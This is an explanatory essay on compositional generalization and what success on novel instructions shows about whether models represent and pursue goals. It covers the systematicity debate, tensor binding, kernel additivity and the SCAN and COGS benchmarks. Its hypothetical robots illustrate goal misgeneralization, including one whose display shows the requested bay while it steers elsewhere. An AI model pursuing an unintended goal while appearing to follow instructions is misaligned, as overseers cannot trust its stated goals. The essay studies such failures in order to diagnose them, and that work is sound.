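# What success at novel compositional instructions reveals about whether models understand goals

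## The question and the debate about systematic thought

A compositional instruction, such as "Put the spoon in the blue bowl", gets its meaning from its parts and how they are arranged. Most of what people ask of one another has this form, and much of it combines the parts in a new way, yet people rarely have trouble following it. Researchers test artificial systems for the same ability by including every part in training but leaving out some combinations. A system that handles one of the missing combinations has done something that no training example demonstrated. The question is what this success reveals about the system. Philosophers and psychologists were already debating a version of this question in the 1980s, about human beings and about neural networks far smaller than today's.

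Suppose a robot arm has learned from demonstrations to put forks in a blue bowl and spoons in a red one. Someone then tells it to put the spoon in the blue bowl, and it does. We can safely conclude that the arm carried out the instruction. A stronger conclusion is that its controller represented the requested outcome, with the spoon, the bowl and the relation between them as separate parts. An even stronger one is that outcomes stated in this way steer the arm in general, so that it would work towards getting the spoon into the blue bowl even if someone had moved the bowls or hidden the spoon under a cloth. Evidence for the first conclusion is not necessarily evidence for the other two.

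A controller can pass the test with the spoon while pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose the blue bowl stood on the left in every demonstration, and the controller tied the word "blue" to the left-hand bowl. It would pass the test with the blue bowl on the left, but if the bowls were swapped, it would lay the spoon neatly in the red one. Position here is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. The table with the swapped bowls is out of distribution, which means it differs from the training examples in a way that matters for the task. The specified goal, the outcome that an instruction or a designer states, was a spoon in the blue bowl. The pursued goal, the outcome that the arm's behaviour steers towards across situations, was a spoon in the left-hand bowl. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new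 situations, after a goal that looked right in training. Because the definition requires competence, an arm that drops the spoon on the floor has failed but has not misgeneralized a goal.

### The argument of 1988

The older dispute is about whether a network represents the parts of a sentence at all. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, which models the mind as a web of simple units joined by weighted connections. They defended what they called the classical picture, in which thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as in a conventional computer program.

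Fodor and Pylyshyn began from the observation that anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn the words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They used the term systematicity for the property that speakers have here, which is that being able to handle one combination brings with it the ability to handle its rearrangements. In their notation, whoever can represent aRb (a stands in relation R to b) can also represent bRa. They thought this held for animals too, since it would be strange if an animal could learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

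The explanation is that if a sentence consists of words in a structure, such as noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, then anyone who has mastered the words and the structure can understand all the rearrangements. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so the same reasoning applies to thought. The thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John must be made of the same parts.

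A symbolic system needs almost nothing extra to have this property. To store LOVES(John, girl), it needs a symbol for each person, a symbol for the relation and a rule for filling the slots, and these are enough to store LOVES(girl, John) too. One can build a symbolic system with gaps, such as the grammar Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) describe in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, which allows only one particular name in the first slot. But the restriction takes an additional rule that has to be justified, which is why they write that symbolic systems are systematic "by default".

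A network could have one unit for the thought aRb and another for bRa. The labels help the human reader but have no effect in the network, where having one unit is unconnected to having the other. Splitting the thoughts into features does not help if the features are themselves indivisible. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a scheme with a feature "John-agent", for John as the one who loves, and objected that this feature is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle". Such a network can contain both thoughts, but it can equally well contain only one of them, or any arbitrary set of thoughts. Since real minds do not have such gaps, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, though a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic mind runs.

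Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing in a network's architecture makes it behave systematically, not that no network could. Their argument has a consequence for testing AI systems that is narrower than their conclusion about minds and harder to dispute. Success on aRb is a reason to expect success on bRa only if the system uses the same parts for both.

### A network with parts

The most influential reply set out to supply those parts. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, divides a structure into roles, which are the slots, and fillers, which are whatever occupies them. Each role and each filler gets a vector, that is, a list of numbers giving the activity of a set of units. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the one by every number in the other, an operation called the tensor product and written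 ⊗. The whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

structure = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Made-up numbers show what the multiplication achieves. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of beloved (0, 1). Adding John to Mary gives (2, 0) whoever loves whom, so plain addition loses the very thing at issue. Binding before adding gives a small grid for each sentence, here with a semicolon between its two rows:

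John loves Mary = (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1) = [1, 1; 1, −1]

Mary loves John = (1, −1) ⊗ (1, 0) + (1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1) = [1, 1; −1, 1]

The grids differ, but John's pattern (1, 1) appears unchanged in both, as the first column when he is the lover and as the second when he is the beloved, so "John as lover" and "John as beloved" are no longer unrelated features. Smolensky proved that a network can recover the constituents with complete accuracy if the structure does not exceed the network's capacity.

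In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) defends the classical picture with a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought (an inner code with sentence-like structure), it is not an alternative to the classical theory. Smolensky rejects the second half. In his view, the patterns in a network have useful symbolic descriptions, but the processing mostly satisfies many soft constraints in parallel, and only a few mental operations manipulate symbols step by step. However, as Goodale and Mascarenhas point out, he agreed that it takes considerable ingenuity to give a network what symbolic systems have automatically.

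The dilemma is a problem for theories of the human mind, but it has little force against a robot arm, since nobody would consider the arm worse if its network turned out to implement symbols. For the arm, the important fact is that Smolensky worked out the bindings by hand. He showed that a network can hold structured representations, but whether training on examples produces them is a separate empirical question.

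### How systematic are people?

Other critics questioned the premise that cognition is systematic. Van Gelder and Niklasson (1994), in *Classicalism and Cognitive Architecture*, observe that the body of the 1988 paper cites no empirical work to support it. They test the premise on modus tollens, one of the simplest forms of inference, which concludes "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q". On the classical view, the content of P and Q should make no difference because the form is the same. But in a 1983 study of working scientists, only 41% recognised the inference as valid when it was written in letters, compared with 69% of another group who read it in a story about a dog. Training in logic did not close the gap (53% against 91%). Van Gelder and Niklasson warn against relying too heavily on these figures alone, but many other experiments on reasoning show the same dependence on familiar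 content.

Language also has gaps in how words can be combined. In *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought*, Johnson (2004) collects pairs of words that belong to the same grammatical kind but cannot always replace each other. John can put his gear down but cannot simply "put his gear", and he can stow his gear but cannot "stow his gear down". Alice can show Martha the book but cannot "describe Martha the book". Johnson concludes that natural language is not systematic in the sense usually intended, and doubts that anyone has clearly defined that sense.

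Phillips and Halford's *Systematicity* reports psychological evidence on the other side, in which people do generalize purely from structure. In their simulations, two common kinds of network fell short of the human subjects, while networks built on tensor products did not. Also, none of Johnson's examples bears on the swap of John and Mary. The critics have shown that human thought is not completely systematic, and that the word means little until someone specifies which rearrangements ought to go together. A machine that handles most rearrangements and fails on a few may therefore be doing no worse than a physicist faced with P and Q.

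### How new is the new combination?

In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1992), Robert Hadley asks how far the test sentence departs from the training sentences and distinguishes three levels.

Weak systematicity is the ability to handle new sentences in which each word fills a grammatical position it also filled in training. A network trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" shows it by handling "Mary loves John", because the training sentences already included Mary as a subject and John as an object.

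Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside sentences. The network can handle "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", provided that it was trained on a simple sentence with Tom as the object, such as "Jane saw Tom".

Strong systematicity means handling a word in a sentence position where the learner has never encountered it. Hadley's example is a child at the zoo who hears her mother say "look at the otter", asks what an otter is, and soon says "this otter is chasing the other one". She uses "otter" as the subject of a sentence without ever having heard it used that way. Hadley places people at this level because children can do this within minutes of learning a noun.

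Later accounts of the scale are stricter and require a strongly systematic network to also handle embedded clauses with words in new positions. In applying the scale to a network, Frank accepts Christiansen and Chater's objection that nobody has properly defined "position", and settles for distinguishing whether a noun is a subject or an object.

Even so, some results look less impressive when judged on this scale. Hadley examined a network by St. John and McClelland that gave the correct meaning for 97% of 250 sentences it had never met. The researchers had generated all 2,000 active and passive sentences that ten nouns and ten verbs allow, and trained the network on the other 1,750. Each noun fills each position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A noun could have been missing from a position in training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences, which a random draw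 would practically never produce. The network had therefore almost certainly seen every noun in every position before the test. Hadley credits it with weak systematicity and finds no sign that the test required more.

By this measure, the instruction about the spoon and the blue bowl is also a weak test, because the arm had already moved spoons and put things in the blue bowl during training. Telling it to put the blue bowl on a plate, when it had only ever put things in bowls and never moved one, would be a much harder test.

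### What behaviour can settle

Hadley's scale grades performance, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about what produces it. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) criticise the machine-learning literature for conflating the two. Behavioural systematicity means producing correct outputs across rearranged and held-out combinations. Representational systematicity requires internal states in which each part has its own reusable representation, and processing that depends on those representations. Most benchmarks measure only behaviour, though the papers presenting them often cite Fodor and Pylyshyn.

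Goodale and Mascarenhas use a tiny imagined language to show that behaviour can be systematic even when the mechanism behind it doesn't explain why. The language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The easiest way to implement it is with a list. A speaker with the list makes no mistakes and covers every rearrangement, so its behaviour is perfectly systematic, but nothing about a list explains why it has these four entries and not three. If bRa were removed, the other entries would still work, whereas a system that builds sentences from a, b and R could not lose that sentence without a change to the parts or to the rule that combines them. Goodale and Mascarenhas also report that a network celebrated for meeting the 1988 challenge fails on slight variants of its own test strings.

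Ned Block had extended the same idea to conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued against the view that intelligence is nothing more than the disposition, or the capacity, to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. His counterexample is a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a fixed length. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that open with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge answers, it narrows the list and does the same again. Its replies are always sensible, but in Block's view it has no intelligence at all. He defends psychologism, his name for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. That processing need not resemble ours, so Martians with quite different inner workings would count as intelligent.

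Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes the example, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Nobody could build the machine either, because its list would be astronomically long. This second objection has some force for a trained system. A held-out combination is missing from the training examples, so success on it rules out the simplest lookup table, which stores those examples whole. But many other devices could store pieces of sentences and splice them together, and a few held-out combinations may not distinguish these from a system with a full grammar.

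How much we can conclude from a test result therefore depends on the test. Psychologists use the term operationalization for measuring something unobservable through something observable, such as measuring memory by the recall of a list. The observable measure can mislead. Experimenters once gave animals a pair of matching items, asked them to choose another matching pair, and took success to show that they understood the relation "same". Later work showed that some animals were using a shortcut, responding to how varied the set of items was. Vegner and colleagues distinguish three cases with this danger in mind.

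In one case, the system behaves systematically, but nobody has shown that the task requires it to. Neither success nor failure on that task would then be evidence about the system's representations.

In another case, the task does demand systematicity and the system succeeds. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, the system must have systematic representations. This conclusion depends on their theory, so researchers have to confirm it by examining the network's internal workings, as mechanistic interpretability does. They also have to show that the information they find affects the network's output, because a network can carry information it doesn't use. A system that passed a sound test without systematic representations would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge outright.

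The remaining case is a system that fails a sound test. It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them. An experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, described by Vegner and colleagues, shows that the second explanation is a real possibility. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on problems generated by recombining a set of hidden variables. The researchers could decode those variables from the network's activity, but the network did not use them on out-of-distribution problems and failed. It succeeded only after the researchers attached another network that took the decoded variables as input.

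Linguists know this pattern as the difference between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. Block's machine shows that performance can exceed the competence one would like to infer from it, but performance can also fall short of a competence that is there. "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" defeats most readers, who easily follow the long nursery-rhyme sentence about the house that Jack built, although both nest clauses within clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute the difficulty of the first sentence to limited mental resources and deny that it shows any lack of grammar. This defence is fair when there is independent evidence of the limit, such as a known bound on memory. Without such evidence, it could excuse any failure, and the claim of competence would no longer predict anything.

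The discussion so far concerns the ability to have a thought, and someone can think that John loves the girl without trying to make it true. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss goals in a footnote responding to Smolensky, who had suggested that a river is not a cognitive system because it cannot satisfy a large range of goals under a large range of conditions. They replied that this depends on how one counts goals, since a river bound for the sea must first get halfway there, then half of the remaining distance, and so on, and each step could count as a goal. They wrote that people differ from rivers because states representing goals help to cause what people do, while no such states help to cause a river's flow. By that standard, a record of "spoon in the blue bowl" in the arm's controller is a goal of the arm only if it drives the movement, which can be tested by swapping the bowls and seeing whether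 the arm still goes to the blue one.

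## Two readings of success and what each predicts about goals

If an internal record of the goal "spoon in the blue bowl" controls the robot arm, it should still do so when no demonstration covered the table setup or the request. Whether it does depends on how the model came to succeed. On the structured reading, the model succeeds by representing the parts of an instruction and how they are arranged. On the fragment reading, it succeeds by matching the instruction to familiar pieces of training and joining those that fit, so its success depends on how close the instruction is to the training examples.

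Either reading, stated this loosely, can survive any result. Its defenders can attribute a failure to noise, or decide after a success that the right fragments must have been there already. Both readings are testable only if they make predictions that someone can write down before the test.

The structured reading predicts that a system's reliability on each part determines its score on every combination, whether or not that combination appeared in training. It also predicts that the system's errors do not depend on which combinations it was trained on. The reading is wrong about a system that does much worse on untrained combinations, or whose mistakes cluster around trained ones.

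The fragment reading predicts that a system will succeed less often as instructions get further from its training examples, and that when it fails, it will carry out a familiar combination instead. Such a failure would be goal misgeneralization, because the system would be pursuing a neighbouring goal rather than the specified one. If a system handles combinations far from its training examples as well as near ones, the fragment reading is wrong about that system.

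### A warehouse with 25 orders

A hypothetical warehouse robot delivers five items to five bays. Its trainers demonstrate only five of the 25 possible orders: mug to bay 1, kettle to bay 2, book to bay 3, vase to bay 4 and clock to bay 5. After training, the robot picks up its intended item 95% of the time and reaches its intended bay 95% of the time. Item and bay errors are independent, and each is equally likely to be any of the four wrong options.

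If the structured reading is right, each order succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so about 18 of the 20 undemonstrated orders should succeed. The two or so failures would be random slips, and only about a quarter of them would reproduce a demonstrated order, such as taking the mug to bay 1.

On the purest form of the fragment reading, an order to take the mug to bay 2 half matches two demonstrations (mug to bay 1 and kettle to bay 2), and the robot carries out one of them. It does so with its usual skill, so about 18 of the 20 deliveries would be flawless executions of the wrong order. The robot would carry out the order it was given only when a slip happened to produce the correct delivery, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 4, or about 0.012 (roughly one in 84 orders). Both robots score 90% on the five demonstrated orders, so tests on familiar orders cannot distinguish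 them.

All 20 new orders are equally far from training, since each shares its object with one demonstration and its bay with another. To test whether success falls with distance from training, the trainers would have to demonstrate some objects at more bays than others, for example by taking the mug to four bays and the clock to one.

A worse problem is that the demonstrations do not show which word specifies the object and which specifies the destination. The mug always went to bay 1, so "mug" predicts the destination just as well as "bay 1" does. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, prove a similar result for language models trained on worked solutions. If each problem comes with one standard solution, a model can reproduce all the solutions without separating the steps from their usual contexts. They also prove that a model that has separated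 the steps can recombine them in new problems, provided that its training contained every local connection those problems need. Even a structured system therefore needs training examples that vary the parts separately.

### Distance and reversion in trained systems

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines "nearness to training" exactly. Suppose the staff also call bay 2 "the dock". A learner that sees "mug to bay 2" and "mug to the dock" end in the same delivery has some evidence that the two phrases are interchangeable, and each additional shared context adds to that evidence. If the learner has also seen "kettle to bay 2", it can swap the phrases and handle "kettle to the dock". A training set's coverage consists of its examples plus everything reachable from them through such swaps, and the paper defines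 pattern matching as generalization inside coverage.

Researchers tested this on small language models that had to look up a result in one random table and use it to search another. Accuracy on new combinations rose with the number of shared contexts, and combinations with few shared contexts improved slowly even with very long training. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance (1 in 50), but those tests used table entries missing from training, which no learner could have inferred, so the gradual rise inside coverage is better evidence for the fragment reading.

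The same experiment also makes the two readings harder to separate. Where the evidence for a swap was strong, the networks formed similar internal states for inputs with the same intermediate result. Chang and colleagues intervened on these states and confirmed that they affected the output. Matching fragments can produce something like the reusable parts that the structured reading requires, at least within coverage.

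*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the warehouse example. A simulated robot had to put one of four objects in one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. For each held-out task, the researchers counted how many of its three pairs (object and container, object and button, container and button) had appeared in training. With the number of training tasks fixed, success generally rose with this count, as the fragment reading predicts. But when they chose 16 training tasks that included every pair exactly once, the robot succeeded on 78.2% of trials on the other 48 tasks, against 78.6% overall after training on all 64. The same kind of network behaved as the fragment reading predicts after one set of demonstrations and nearly as the structured reading predicts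 after another.

The prediction about errors can also be tested. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, fine-tuned six robot models on pairings like those in the warehouse, for instance with each colour tied to one kind of object. They then told the robot to grasp a blue cup when the scene contained only a blue star and a red cup, both familiar from training. Neither object matches the instruction, so the robot's choice shows whether it follows the colour word or the object word. All six models followed colour more often than object type, and in one of them about 79% of the scored choices followed colour. The score excludes all other outcomes, so it measures which familiar object the robot reverts to, but not how often it reverts. Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, describe a similar reversion with cubes and plates.

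### Representing one goal and pursuing another

A third possibility is that a system could represent any goal you state while something else determines which goal it pursues. Suppose the warehouse staff always switch on a light over the bay named in the order. The robot parses every order correctly and shows it on a screen, but it steers toward the light. It would complete about 18 of the 20 new orders, as the structured reading predicts. If someone then left the wrong light on, the robot would take the mug to the bay under that light while its screen still showed the right bay.

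A test that only recombines items and bays could not expose this robot. As with the swapped bowls, the test has to change the situation but keep the instruction the same. The dispute over whether GPT-4's knowledge of human values amounts to caring about them concerns the same gap.

Wang and colleagues trained a robot on four of the 64 tasks, in which each object, container and button appeared once. It did well on those four but succeeded on only 0.4% of trials on the rest. After further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, that figure rose to 54.7%, far better than a robot trained from scratch with the same total budget. Wang and colleagues conclude that the robot had already learned the movements but could not use unfamiliar instructions to direct them. Because the further training included every task, the 54.7% measures how fast the robot learned to connect instructions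 to movements, not its success on untrained combinations. The result also does not show whether the network represented the requested outcome before the extra training or only had the movements available.

### How far one success should move us

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence from a single success. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds after = odds before × P(success | structured) ÷ P(success | fragment)

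Suppose we give each reading a 50% chance, and the robot then delivers the mug to bay 2. That success has a probability of 0.9025 under the structured reading and 0.012 under the other, a ratio of about 76, so our confidence in the structured reading rises to 99%. One success is nearly decisive here only because we know exactly which five orders the trainers demonstrated.

With most large models we do not know this. Let c be the probability that the supposedly new order was in the training data after all. A fragment robot then succeeds with probability 0.9025c + 0.012(1 − c), and the same success is worth much less:

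| Chance that the order was in training | Confidence in the structured reading after one success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 90% | 53% |

Further successes help if each order had an independent chance of being in the training data. But often the doubt is whether someone posted the whole test online before the developers collected their data. If the chance of that is 50%, a fragment robot is at least half as likely as a structured robot to produce any run of successes, however long. The successes can therefore favor the structured robot by at most 2 to 1, so if we start from even odds, our confidence that the robot is structured can't exceed 67%.

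A failure is stronger evidence than a success. With the same 50% doubt about a single order, one failure lowers our confidence in the structured reading from 50% to 15%. If the robot fails by reproducing a demonstrated order, our confidence falls to about 5%, because random slips would rarely produce that result. Testers who record only whether a system succeeded, and not how it failed, lose some of their best evidence.

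Because we don't know what large models were trained on, Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models trained for the purpose. But even a complete list of the training examples may not be enough to support such claims, as Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers to apply chains of simple operations to strings of letters, such as keeping only the vowels or finding the most common letter. If the most common letter in a string is a vowel, these two operations give the same answer in either order. A chain can therefore be new as a sequence but do the same thing as a chain the model was trained on.

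Models that learned to give only the final answer solved almost no new chains when none had an equivalent in training, and roughly 80% when all of them did. Models that learned to write out the intermediate results solved almost all new chains of the length they had trained on, even without equivalents, so the transformer architecture itself did not cause the failures. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a combination should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new. The c in the calculation above should therefore include the chance that training contained an equivalent of the test order.

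### When adding up the parts is enough

The calculation also assumes that a system without structured representations will fail on new combinations. For some tasks this is false. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, work out which ones for kernel models, which answer by comparing a new input x with every training example:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

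Here K measures the similarity between two inputs, and the model learns the weights a₁, a₂ and so on. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share, so the model cannot use, say, the resemblance between a mug and a vase.

When a new order combines an item and a bay that never occurred together in training, the training examples that share its item add an amount that depends only on the item, those that share its bay add an amount that depends only on the bay, and the rest add a constant. The answer is therefore one value for the item plus one value for the bay. A trained order also gets a value for the pair itself, which allows the model to memorize any training set. When inputs have three or more parts, a new input gets a value for each part and for each smaller combination of its parts that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this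 conjunction-wise additivity, where a conjunction is any such combination.

Such a model can follow the instruction "Bring the red one". Training has already paired the word "red" with the colour, and when the instruction says "red", the colour adds to an object's value whether the object is a mug or a clock. The model can therefore pick out a red clock, even if it has never seen one, by adding the value of the word–colour pair to the value of the clock.

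The parts of "Bring it unless it is fragile" interact, because fragility matters under this order but not under a plain "Bring it". A model can still handle both orders by addition. It can start from a score of 1.5, subtract 1 if the order contains the exception, subtract 1 if the object is fragile, and bring the object if the score is above zero. The score falls below zero only when the order contains the exception and the object is fragile. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore class rules built from a simple "and" or "or" as additive.

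Addition breaks down once there is also an order with the opposite effect, "Bring it only if it is fragile". Suppose the robot has met both orders with other objects, and has met the vase and the book under other orders, but all four pairings are new. Write u for the value of "unless", o for "only if", v for the vase and b for the book. The right answers require:

u + b > 0 and o + v > 0, but u + v < 0 and o + b < 0

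Adding the first two conditions shows that u + o + v + b must be positive, and adding the other two shows that it must be negative, so no values satisfy all four. Logicians call this pattern exclusive or. The same obstacle prevents kernel models from inferring that A is equivalent to C from the facts that A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C. But they can infer that A ranks above C when A ranks above B and B ranks above C, because giving each item a rank and subtracting is enough.

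A model can handle an instruction whose parts interact if its training included the interacting pair. For example, a robot that has practised "only if it is fragile" with the vase can follow that instruction when the destination is new. Wang and colleagues studied a task where a robot had to keep a first object out of the container meant for a second. With the number of training tasks fixed, the robot broke this rule less often on new tasks when its training had included more pairings of the first object with the second object's container.

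Even on additive tasks, kernel models can go wrong in two ways. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one of them memorization leak. It occurs when a model gives part of the credit for a correct training answer to the memorized pair, which is no help with a new pair. In their example, the model has to add two hidden numbers, and training covers every pair that includes one of p particular numbers. Its answers to new sums come out too small by a constant factor:

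m = pS ÷ (1 + (p − 2)S)

S is the share of the model's representation that each single part takes up, and it is 0.5 when pairs take up none of it. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model answers 4 when the sum is 6. With p = 3, m rises to 0.86.

The other failure is shortcut bias. In one task, a context cue determined which of two features mattered, and in the hardest version the cue alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the training examples. The models that failed relied on the cue, memorized the exceptions, and got every new combination wrong. Image-recognition networks trained on a version of this task also scored below chance.

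In the warehouse, every item predicts its bay, so the shortcut is perfect. A kernel model asked to take the mug to bay 2 would give bays 1 and 2 the same score, because the instruction matches the mug and kettle demonstrations equally well. Something else has to break the tie, such as the bias towards colour that Qi and colleagues found.

How far this applies to neural networks depends on how they learn. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) explains that kernel models describe learning exactly in very wide networks and in those with large initial weights, but other networks have biases that no kernel captures. Lippl and Stachenfeld's image networks changed their internal representations during training, so the strict theory doesn't cover them, yet sums of values still predicted their answers well on additive tasks. On the equivalence task,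 networks that learned new internal features succeeded where kernel models failed, so neural networks in general are not limited to addition. But a robot could fetch its first red clock just by comparing it with stored examples. The structured reading would have much stronger support if the robot handled both the vase and the book correctly under "unless" and "only if", with all four pairings new.

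## Artificial command languages

The test with "unless" and "only if" requires knowing everything the robot has practised. Researchers can know this if they invent a small language, list every sentence its grammar allows and choose which ones to keep out of training. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built the best-known language of this kind, SCAN, to test Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument on modern neural networks.

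A SCAN command describes a series of movements, and the network has to translate it into a list of actions. No robot carries out these actions, and "JUMP" is just a symbol the network outputs. SCAN can test whether a network follows an instruction, and the errors give clues to how the network represents that instruction. SCAN can't show whether a goal guides the network's behavior, because the task has no outcome for the network to aim for.

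### The 20,910 commands of SCAN

SCAN has 13 words and six actions. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" each stand for one action, as do the phrases "turn left" and "turn right". Adding "left" to a verb puts a left turn before the action, "opposite left" puts two left turns before it, and "around left" repeats the turn and the action four times, for a full circle. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat a phrase, "and" joins two phrases in the order given, and "after" joins them in reverse order.

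Take the command "jump opposite left after walk around left". Because of "after", the second phrase comes first, so the translation begins with "walk around left":

LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK

Then comes "jump opposite left":

LTURN LTURN JUMP

The whole command takes 11 actions.

The grammar produces 34 basic phrases, from "walk" to "turn around right". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is either one of these or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands.

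Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, compress it into a list of numbers and then produce the actions one by one. They tried 180 configurations and ran almost all of them five times on each test. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration. An answer counts as correct only if every action is right.

| Test | Training | Test commands | Best accuracy |
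|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | 16,990 commands of up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands of 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" alone, and all commands without it | 1,208 commands that combine it with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" alone, and all commands without it | 7,706 commands that combine it with other words | 1.2% |

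On the random test, one network reached about 54% accuracy after training on only 2% of the commands, and about 93% after training on 4%. Almost every command joins two of the 102 phrases, so even the 2% sample (about 420 commands) contains each phrase about eight times on average. In a new command such as "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", only the pairing of the phrases is new. Lake and Baroni conclude that networks can succeed here by "mix-and-match", joining stretches of command they have already learned to translate. The fragment and structured readings predict this success equally well, so the 99.8% score doesn't favor either one.

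One command in the length test is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 16 + 9 = 25 actions. The networks had practised both halves, but not together. Nearly all the correct answers were at the shortest of the new lengths, and their commands had eight or nine words, like those paired with the longest action sequences in training. Success fell with distance from training, as the fragment reading predicts. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni made them continue to the correct length, the best accuracy rose to 60.2%.

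Most commands in the length test also contain an unfamiliar pairing of "around" and "thrice", so length is not the only thing that is new. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that a phrase like "walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions by itself, so the 22-action limit removes every phrase of this form from training. The eight such phrases occur in 3,144 commands, or 80% of the test.

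The "jump" test comes closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, and it requires strong systematicity on Hadley's scale, since "jump" has to work in positions where it never occurred in training. To see why one network failed, Lake and Baroni compared the vectors it produced for different commands, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so it could not apply what it had learned about "run twice" to "jump twice".

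The networks did much better on "turn left" because they had plenty of practice with the action. LTURN occurs in the translation of "walk left" and every other phrase containing a left turn. The test is also narrower, since "turn opposite left" and "turn around left" stayed in training. Still, one network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". The structured reading does not explain why a system would manage the harder command and fail the easier one.

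### Was the test fair?

The networks may have failed with "jump" because nothing in the training data showed that it was a verb. The data fit a grammar in which "jump" combines with words like "twice", as "walk" does, but they also fit one in which it only stands alone, as "hello" does in English. Geiger, Cases and colleagues, in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test is fair only if the training data are enough to support the generalization it tests. People find "jump twice" easy partly because they already know that "jump" is a verb.

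Lake and Baroni anticipated this objection and added a few commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combined commands was 38.3% with eight such examples and 88.4% with 32. They argued that a system with rules would have generalized immediately.

*Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) repeated Lake and Baroni's experiment with a different training procedure and with attention, which lets a network look back at particular words of the command. With eight extra commands, out of more than 7,700, the two best networks reached about 99%. Eight commands could hardly have supplied the missing combinations one by one, so most of the original failure came from the details of training and a lack of evidence about what kind of word "jump" was. Translation from English to French improved similarly. After training with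 the invented sentence "I am daxy", Lake and Baroni's network had correctly translated one of eight new sentences with "daxy", while the new network averaged 70.8%.

Fairness is also an issue for COGS, a benchmark that Kim and Linzen published in 2020. In COGS, a network has to translate English sentences into logical formulas. For "A balloon was drawn by Emma", the formula has to show that Emma did the drawing and the balloon was what she drew. Of the 21 kinds of generalization that COGS tests, 18 involve a word in an unfamiliar role and three involve an unfamiliar sentence structure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) report that ordinary sequence-to-sequence networks can do well on the word tasks but score close to zero on the structural ones, even when they only have to predict the syntax.

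One of the three structural tasks is less fair than the other two. In it, a phrase like "on the table" describes the subject of the sentence, although in training such phrases described only objects. A learner who concluded that only objects can take them would fit the training data perfectly, and natural languages do have arbitrary gaps like this, as Johnson's examples of "put" and "stow" show. Failing this task is therefore weak evidence against the structured reading. In the other two tasks, phrases nest more deeply than in training. A grammar needs an extra rule to limit nesting depth, so a learner with a grammar should expect deeper nesting to work. Failing these tasks is stronger evidence against the structured reading, unless the learner has run out of memory.

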